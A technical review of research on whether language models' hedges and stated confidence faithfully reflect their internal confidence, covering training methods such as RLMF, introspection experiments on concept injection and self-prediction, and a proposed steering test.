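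### Rewarding faithful confidence

Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), from Liu and colleagues' 2026 paper, trains a model to state its confidence as a number and uses a second model to add the hedging. The researchers applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, up to 8 billion parameters.

During training, the model writes 32 answers to each question and puts a confidence from 0 to 1 after every sentence. A judge model estimates the internal confidence $g_i$ in each sentence by comparing it with sampled answers. If $c_i$ is the confidence the model stated and $N$ is the number of sentences, the main reward is

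$$r_{\text{faith}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[1-(c_i-g_i)^2\bigr]$$

This counts twelve times as much as the reward for a correct answer. The model also gets smaller rewards for confidence that matches its accuracy and for using the right format. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers that scored above their group's average.

The metacognitive part adds a self-assessment. After each answer, the model rates from 0 to 1 how well its stated confidence matches its internal confidence. The program compares this rating, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences in which the two differ by less than 0.10:

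$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

If an answer is more faithful than average, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by $1+Z$. Suppose a one-sentence answer has a stated confidence of 0.60 and a sampled confidence of 0.55, so $F_{\text{gold}}$ is 1. If the model rated its own faithfulness at 0.9, $Z$ is 0.99 and that part of the signal nearly doubles. With a self-rating of 0.2, $Z$ is 0.36 and that part grows by only 36%.

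The researchers also use the model's self-ratings to select training questions. Before training, the model answers PopQA questions with hedges and rates from 0 to 100 how well its wording matches its confidence. The researchers keep the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest. For Qwen3 8B, this selection led to a faithfulness score (cMFG*) of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for random questions and 0.72 for questions chosen by measured faithfulness. Accuracy was 57% with selection by self-rating but only 23% with random selection.

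In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the answer using a list of hedges that fit each sentence's confidence score. It can adapt the style to the audience without further training. Human raters preferred the results to FUT's hedges at least 95% of the time for diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability to the context.

The paper tested several methods on the same ten datasets:

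| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG | cMFG* | Accuracy | Qwen3 8B: cMFG | cMFG* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for hedges | 0.52 | 0.60 | 31% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.64 | 0.67 | 28% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.69 | 0.66 | 31% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without self-assessment | 0.78 | 0.77 | 40% | 0.47 | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, numbers | 0.82 | 0.84 | 41% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 57% |
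| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.84 | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 57% |

On cMFG, RLMF is the only method here that beats constant medium hedging in both models. A constant hedge would also score RLMF's 0.83 on cMFG* if the model's confidence covered a range only 0.68 wide. But on PopQA, RLMF was about equally faithful at every level of internal confidence, whereas a constant medium hedge would be faithful in the middle and poor at both ends. The trained models must therefore be adjusting their numbers to their confidence.

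FUT did much worse here than in its own paper, and Qwen3 8B lost 17 points of accuracy with FUT. Most of the ten datasets are unlike the trivia used in FUT training, which probably explains part of the difference.

The benefit of the self-assessment is harder to judge. The largest difference was in Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.51 without it and 0.83 with it. Reinforcement learning without it often produced gibberish after unclosed tags, so the comparison may partly reflect broken output. In Llama, the difference was 0.07. Liu and colleagues also report that the models got better at predicting their own faithfulness during training. But a model that always rated itself at 0.9 would also seem to get better at this if its actual faithfulness rose towards 0.9.

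The models seem to generalise well from PopQA to mathematics, science and other tasks. Training on three other datasets instead gave scores of 0.80 or 0.81. But to teach the models the output format, the researchers had first fine-tuned them on up to 200 examples from each of the ten tasks, with the sampled confidence after every sentence. The results therefore don't show how well RLMF would work on a kind of task the models had never seen.

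Reinforcement learning can also change the confidence that the model is supposed to report. A model that splits its answers evenly between 1998 and 1999 can earn the full faithfulness reward either by stating 50% or by settling on 1998 and stating 100%. The ten-point rise in Llama's accuracy shows that training changed its answers as well as its confidence scores. That change may be welcome, but it differs from FUT's aim of putting the model's existing confidence into words.

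### Weak and failed attempts

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, tried to make stated confidence match token probability on multiple-choice questions. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The rejected reply was the model's own, and the preferred reply was a copy in which the researchers had replaced the stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen option letter. For example, if a model chose B with a stated confidence of 95% and a token probability of 71%, the training favoured "B, 71%" over "B, 95%".

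The method worked in only one of three instruction-tuned models. These are averages over four question sets:

| Model | Gap between stated confidence and token probability | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.9 → 5.0 points | 0.34 → 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.0 → 48.9 points | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7 → 44.0 points | 0.28 → 0.23 |

Even Gemma's improvement may be smaller than it looks. Its stated and internal confidence were already mostly between 90% and 100%, and the researchers warn that training may have pushed its stated confidence further towards the top. A model that always stated 97% would also have a small gap between the two. The rise in rank correlation suggests that training did a little more than raise Gemma's stated confidence.

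In Mistral, the gap doubled but varied less from question to question, so training seems to have moved the numbers to a new level that was also wrong. This may be because a pair of replies that ranks 71% above 95% doesn't penalize overshooting to 20%. The RLMF reward does, since it depends on the size of the gap. The training was meant to affect only confidence, but accuracy also changed. Mistral's fell from 33% to 21% on TruthfulQA, while Llama's rose on all four sets.

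In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) registered the plan and criteria for success in advance. The study used the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which stated close to maximum confidence in almost every answer before fine-tuning. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli then fine-tuned it on its most common answer to each question, followed by a confidence percentage based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

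The training set included only questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn errors. Nearly all of the 1,107 remaining questions had high confidence targets. After training, the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Because the set had almost no examples of low confidence, training gave the model no incentive to state anything other than 95%.

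After the planned version failed, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages scored 0.501, so the gain came from the link between answers and percentages. But the model nearly always stated one of two confidence levels, 5% for about half its answers (22% of which were right) and 95% for nearly all the rest (77% of which were right). Accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training. The result comes from one model and one training run, and Cacioli presents it as exploratory.

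The percentages also measure accuracy rather than self-consistency, despite the paper's title. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its internal confidence would be 100%, but the training target would be 5%. The ten-sample signal had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999 because it was calculated using the correct answers, so it isn't a realistic ceiling for what a model could report about itself. A better comparison is a probe on the original model's activations, which had an AUROC of up to 0.837, and the trained model's reports still fell short of that.

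On MMLU, which was not used in training, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54% to 77%. The cause is unclear, because training also changed the format of the replies. The control doesn't help identify the cause, since software could find an answer in only 66 of its 498 replies.

### Rewriting answers after the fact

Another option is to edit a model's answers without changing the model. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this for five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. In the version that worked best, the model answers a question 20 times and software groups the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the confidence estimate, and a curve fitted on graded answers converts it into a probability of being right. A program then finds the five phrases closest to that probability in a list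 of hedges, and gpt-oss-20b rewrites the answer using them.

For example, if 14 of 20 answers agree, the estimate is 70%. If the curve shows that such answers are right only 45% of the time, the editor might receive phrases such as "it's possible that". The target is accuracy, so a model that is consistently wrong on a topic should end up with wording that expresses low confidence.

Yeh and colleagues report gains in "faithfulness", but they use the word for how little the truth would surprise a reader. They represent readers' beliefs about an answer as a beta distribution $S$ with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and $\alpha+\beta$ is larger when readers agree more. Learning whether the answer was right adds 1 to $\alpha$, and learning that it was wrong adds 1 to $\beta$, giving an updated distribution $S^*$. The score is

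$$\mathrm{FD}=(\alpha+\beta)\,\mathrm{KL}(S^*\,\|\,S)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the update moved the distribution. With $\alpha=8$ and $\beta=2$, readers think on average that the answer is 80% likely to be right. The score is 0.12 if it is right and 1.80 if it is wrong. The model's internal confidence doesn't appear in the formula.

Rewriting lowered this score by 22% on MMLU and by 66% on both SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and TruthfulQA. It also lowered a version of expected calibration error (ECE) by 50%, 59% and 45% on the same three tests, respectively. The editor's wording followed the target distribution less closely when it received only the distribution's parameters, without the list of phrases.

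Much of the gain may come from sounding less sure about everything. When the researchers fitted the curve on TruthfulQA and applied it to MMLU, the score fell by 60%, far more than with MMLU's own curve. They explain that TruthfulQA teaches a stronger correction, which also suits MMLU. A constant, weaker hedge could produce some of this improvement, because both measures improve when average confidence is closer to accuracy. Comparing AUROC before and after rewriting would show whether the new hedges also separate right answers from wrong ones. The same three small models rated both the phrases for the list and the confidence of the finished replies, so the results depend on people reading hedges as those models do.

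Making a claim less specific is an alternative to hedging it. For example, a model unsure of a launch date might write "in the late 1990s" instead of "probably in 1998". Readers then don't have to interpret a hedge, but they get less information. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) developed a method of this kind, with an adjustable level of vagueness and a statistical guarantee on how often the claims are true.

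### Whose confidence the hedge expresses

In Yeh and colleagues' method, the hedge comes from an external measurement, not from the model assessing its own answer. A program samples the model's answers, graded examples determine how to interpret them, and another model writes the hedge, such as "possibly". The hedge may still be useful to a reader, but it isn't evidence that the model can report its own confidence.

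In RLMF, by contrast, the trained model writes its confidence scores as it answers, without sampling, so the scores have to come from its own computation. Gemini then rewrites the answers, replacing the scores with hedges it chooses from the researchers' list. The rewritten answers are about as faithful as the scores, but they don't show whether the trained model itself would use "probably" consistently.

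FUT comes closest to having the model choose its own hedges. The researchers measured the model's consistency during training, but afterwards the model chooses a hedge in a single pass. It may do this by detecting how strongly it favours an answer, or it may have learned that "almost impossible" usually fits questions about obscure films. Either would raise its faithfulness score, and its success on other trivia questions doesn't show which is happening, because obscure names are a sign of difficulty there too. Training the model on another model's consistency scores could test this. If its hedges then matched its own confidence just as well, they would probably reflect the difficulty of the question rather than anything specific to the model.

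## What would make a hedge a report of an internal state

Suppose a model has learned to hedge according to how well known a film is. If the film is obscure, it writes that someone "might" have directed it. If the film is famous, it writes "almost certainly". It then answers 100 questions about directors. (The numbers are invented, and readers take the two hedges to mean 40% and 95%.)

| Film | Questions | Internal confidence | Confidence the hedge conveys |
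|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, and the model knows the director | 45 | 95% | 95% |
| Obscure, and the model is guessing | 45 | 40% | 40% |
| Obscure, but the model knows the director | 5 | 95% | 40% |
| Famous, but the model is split between two names | 5 | 50% | 95% |

The average gap is only 5 points. Even with the three confidence levels weighted equally, the faithfulness score is 0.83, about as high as the best trained models have reached. But the model's confidence has no effect on its hedges. They usually match because obscurity both lowers the model's confidence and makes it write "might".

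Readers could infer most of what these hedges convey from the question. The hedges fail on the last ten questions, where a report of the model's own confidence would be most useful. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) found a similar problem in methods that predict when a model will give a false answer. Much of these methods' success came from features of the question, and the model's own awareness contributed substantially less than earlier work had suggested.

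### Four criteria, applied to a hedge

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet to count as introspection.

The description must be accurate. For a hedge, this is faithfulness, and the obscure-films model mostly passes.

A hedge must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state it describes, so that if the state were different, the hedge would be too. The obscure-films model's hedges aren't grounded, because it would still write "might" if it learned who directed an obscure film. Even a high correlation between hedges and confidence cannot establish grounding.

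The third condition, internality, is that the state must influence the description inside the network, not through text the model has already written. If a model writes "1998, or perhaps 1999" and then "I'm not sure", any reader could have inferred the second remark from the first. This is a particular concern for reasoning models, whose final hedges follow pages of written doubt. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) shows that written confidence can influence what comes next. The researchers cut off four models' solutions after a faulty step and inserted confidence tags of 95%, 50% or 10%. The inserted tags affected how the models continued, although the models' own tags rarely reflected errors.

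Finally, the description must come from a representation of the state, and not merely translate the state into words. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asking what it is thinking about. It could begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" without representing its own state. Similarly, if several years are candidates for the next word and none has a high probability, a model might produce "probably" simply because it is more likely than any of them. That hedge would be accurate, grounded and internal, but nothing in the network would represent the model's uncertainty.

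Someone who only wants to know how strongly the model favours 1998 doesn't need the fourth condition. Grounding matters more to them, because it determines whether the hedge is still right when a question is harder or easier than it looks.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey tested for introspection by adding known content to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations for "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial succeeded only if the model reported an injection before writing the word and identified the concept.

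At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The vectors did not make the model answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards agreement can't explain the successes.

The model still usually failed to detect the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often produced confused or garbled text. The ability also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept. Base models reported an injected concept no more often when there was one than when there was none.

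In another of Lindsey's experiments, which is closer to hedging, the researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended if they had also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply. A model's comments on its answer can therefore depend on its activations before that answer, as a grounded hedge after an answer might. But these experiments involved artificial states, and none measured confidence.

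### Smaller open models

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no comparable ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara altered their activations, for example by zeroing or scaling them, and asked the models whether anything had changed. None of the models distinguished real alterations from sham ones better than chance. In the two that Ferrara tested most heavily, the AUROC was 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials.

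Both of those models contained information about the alterations. A linear probe detected them with 96% accuracy in Qwen2.5 7B and 75% in Mistral 7B. After Qwen2.5 7B was fine-tuned to report such changes, it classified all 200 test trials correctly.

Confidence carried some information in two of the eight models. Qwen2.5 7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.62 after a real alteration and 0.86 after a sham one, and its confidence distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.647. In GLM-4 9B, confidence predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.587. Ferrara treats only the Qwen result as established, because these were the two highest of eight scores and were not corrected for that selection.

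In these ratings, the model gives its confidence that it has been altered, not its confidence in a fact such as a launch date. An alteration might also lower the number the model gives on any question. Asking the model for an unrelated rating would test this. Lindsey used unrelated yes-or-no questions as a similar test for injected concepts.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which token it was, if any. The text was the same every time, and they scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't get clues from its own writing.

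| Model | Correct position named (chance is 10%) | Correct "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Llama 3.1 8B was also among the models that performed at chance in Ferrara's study. Zou and colleagues tested the models under more favourable conditions, choosing the layer and strength that worked best and keeping the 300 concepts that each model located most accurately. Their figures therefore show what is possible under those conditions, not how often it happens.

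They also found two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. One group influences whether the model reports any change, and the other, which has only one or two heads, helps select the position. Interfering with the first group could suppress a report even when the second supplied the position. If hedging works similarly, a model could have information about its confidence and still make a claim without hedging.

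### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Researchers can also test introspection without using the model's activations. If a model has privileged access to its own state, its report should predict that state better than a second model's report does. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applies this standard to sampling temperature, testing whether a model can judge its own setting better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. The obscure-films model would fail this test, because any model that recognises an obscure title could write the same hedges.

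Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, got a positive result. They fine-tuned a model to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as the second character, without first writing the answer. They then trained another model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
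|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a general difference in ability can't explain the result. More training data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2%.

The study's results on how often a model would give each answer are the most relevant to confidence. Training showed the models only their most likely behaviour, but Llama's predictions also came to reflect how often it would give other answers. In one task, the average error in these predicted frequencies fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training on its own behaviour, compared with 21.3 after training on another model's. The improvement was smaller for other properties of Llama's behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may simulate its answer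 internally and then compute the property it needs. It could, in principle, turn the probability of a simulated answer into a phrase about confidence in the same way.

The models did not have this advantage on every task. They couldn't predict properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting when Llama would change its answer under pressure (76.5% accuracy against 74.5%).

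Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, got a negative result from 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They measured each model's preference between two sentences, such as a grammatical one and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, in two ways. The direct measure is the difference in the sentences' log-probabilities. The other is the preference the model expresses when a prompt asks which sentence is better. If model $A$ has privileged access, its prompted preferences should correlate better with its own direct preferences than with those of another model $B$:

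$$r(\mathrm{Prompted}_A,\mathrm{Direct}_A)>r(\mathrm{Prompted}_A,\mathrm{Direct}_B)$$

This should hold even when $B$ is almost identical to $A$, for example if they differ only in the random numbers used to start training. But Song and colleagues found that how well one model's answers predicted another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, with no extra advantage when they were the same model.

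Song and colleagues argue that Binder and colleagues' comparison was too easy to pass, since Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways besides access to their own states. But the two results are compatible. Before they were trained for the task, Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly, about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer, and Song and colleagues didn't train theirs for it. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) adds that Song and colleagues base their conclusion on null results. It suggests that, if they are right, a model may judge grammar from something like factual knowledge, as one might know a recipe. Hedging could work this way too, if a model has just learned that answers about obscure films are often wrong.

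Tests of whether models can predict their own correctness suggest that a model has, at most, a little information about its correctness that other models lack. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were right. Neither had an advantage on its own answers, and Qwen was better at predicting correctness for both models.

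Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, show how such comparisons can hide a private signal. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. The two kinds of probe usually worked about equally well, but the models were also both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions. On factual questions where only one model was right, probes using the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, though they had none in mathematics. Likewise, only questions whose difficulty doesn't match the model's confidence, like those in the two bottom rows of the films example, can show which of the two its hedges follow.

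These tests concern correctness, but a model might have privileged access only to how strongly it favours an answer. A model with weak introspective access could also fail a test because a capable outsider predicts it better than it predicts itself.

### When asking changes the state

Another problem arises if asking for a rating changes what the rating is supposed to measure. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied this in *Don't Ask*, using eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and asked the model to rate one of these from 0 to 9 after each turn of a conversation.

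The ratings tracked the probes' readings from after the rating question more closely than those from before it. Where the relationship was significant and positive, the earlier readings explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings on average, and the later readings explained 13.6%. The rating questions shifted the readings by about three standard deviations, but so did a question about the length of the previous reply. The later readings may also reflect the rating the model was about to give.

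Steering along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings were at least partly grounded. But they weren't specific, because a rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 cases.

These results concern affective states and may not apply to confidence. Gemma 3 27B's assessment of its answers is present before anyone asks it for a rating. When a model hedges unprompted, there is no question to disrupt its state. Researchers would still need to test whether the hedge is specific to confidence, because "I think" could depend on the sensitivity of the topic or the formality of the conversation as much as on the model's confidence.

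### The experiment that would settle it

The most direct test is to alter a model's internal confidence while holding the text fixed, and see whether its freely written hedges change. It could run as follows:

1. Find questions on which the model's answers are split, such as 55% for 1998 and 45% for 1999.
2. Change its activations while it reads the question, so that 95% of its repeated answers give 1998.
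3. Let it answer in its own words, and compare the hedges in replies that give 1998 with and without the change.
4. Repeat the test with random changes that disrupt the output equally.
5. Apply the same change while the model reports somebody else's belief about the date.

If the hedges report confidence, they should become weaker or disappear in step 3 but not in step 4. Step 5 tests whether the change simply favours assertive words. If the change also turns "Maria thinks it was 1998" into "Maria is certain it was 1998", it has probably affected the wording directly.

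Teaching the model new facts would be less artificial. Binder and colleagues similarly changed GPT-4o's behaviour through further training. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour more often than its old behaviour (35.4% against 21.7%), although it had seen no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. For hedges, researchers could train a model on documents about equally obscure films, naming the directors of only half the films. All the titles would become equally familiar, but the model should stop hedging only about the directors it had learned.

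Several studies have carried out parts of the steering experiment. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), one of the closest, steers a confidence direction in reasoning models and measures whether they reconsider a proposed answer. It also compares this effect with the effect of inserting confident or hedged sentences into the reasoning.

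| Study | What the researchers changed | What they measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues, on abstention | Activations for high or low confidence | Choosing a numbered option to abstain | Written hedges |
| *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* | Activations after the answer | Confidence labels given on request | Written hedges |
| *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* | A direction for stated confidence | Numbers given on request | Written hedges |
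| Ji and colleagues | A direction for sounding doubtful | Hedges and refusals | A separate change in confidence |
| Braun and colleagues | Directions built from words of doubt | Doubt in the generated text | A separate change in confidence |
| *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* | A confidence direction during reasoning | Backtracking and the end of reasoning | Hedges attached to claims |

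The abstention study comes closest to showing that confidence controls what a model does. Its statistical analysis attributes 67% of the steering effect to shifts in probability between abstaining and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how readily the model abstains at a given confidence. But the 67% figure is partly circular, because the shift it measures includes the probability of abstaining. The study would bear more directly on hedges if the researchers built the steering direction from repeated answers to prompts with no option to abstain, then let the model reply in sentences.

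Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, look for grounding by comparing the mechanisms behind a choice and a report. They trained versions of Qwen3 32B to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences, then asked the models to describe those preferences. All the versions they compared chose well, but only some described the preferences accurately. In those versions, the components that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the components that mattered for reporting (a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others).

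A similar comparison could show whether the components that make a model favour 1998 also affect its hedging. The method would first need to be tested on models like the one in the films example, whose reports are accurate for the wrong reason. Atkinson and colleagues compared accurate reports with inaccurate ones, so their result doesn't show that the method can detect an accurate but ungrounded report.

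### Whether there is one confidence to report

All of this assumes that a model has an internal confidence. A sceptic could doubt that because the measures of it disagree. In Gani and colleagues' study of reasoning models, decisiveness closely tracked token predictability but barely tracked estimates from resampling. In Kumaran and colleagues' study of error detection, adding stated confidence to token probabilities and correctness as predictors of which answers Gemma would accept on review raised the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.865.

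Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found another mismatch on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 in two model families, while agreement with three further samples reached 0.765 and 0.790. Rewording the request for confidence while keeping the answer fixed changed the stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average. The study is small, with nine errors from one model and eight from the other, but the mismatch is consistent with the larger studies.

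If one measure puts the model's confidence in the answer 1998 at 55% and another puts it at 90%, there may be no fact about how sure the model is, and so nothing for "probably" to report. Kumaran and colleagues argue for a milder conclusion from their abstention study, that stated confidence and token probabilities each capture only part of an internal representation with several dimensions.

Disagreement between two measures of confidence doesn't alone show whether they measure the same quantity. Two noisy measurements of a single quantity would also differ, and each would improve predictions based on the other. But the sceptic is right that researchers can't assume there is one quantity, especially when changing the measure changes which answers look confident.

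A hedge can still be faithful to a specified quantity. For example, researchers can test whether a model's hedges match how often its repeated answers agree, at a temperature of 1 and with a particular prompt, even if the model has no single underlying confidence. The same hedges might match that rate of agreement well but token probabilities poorly. However, a user can't tell from the word "probably" which quantity it follows.

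Specifying the quantity also clarifies what grounding requires. Sampling consistency describes answers the model would give in other runs, so a hedge in this run can't depend on those answers directly. It can depend on the activations that make those answers likely, and the steering experiment would change those activations.
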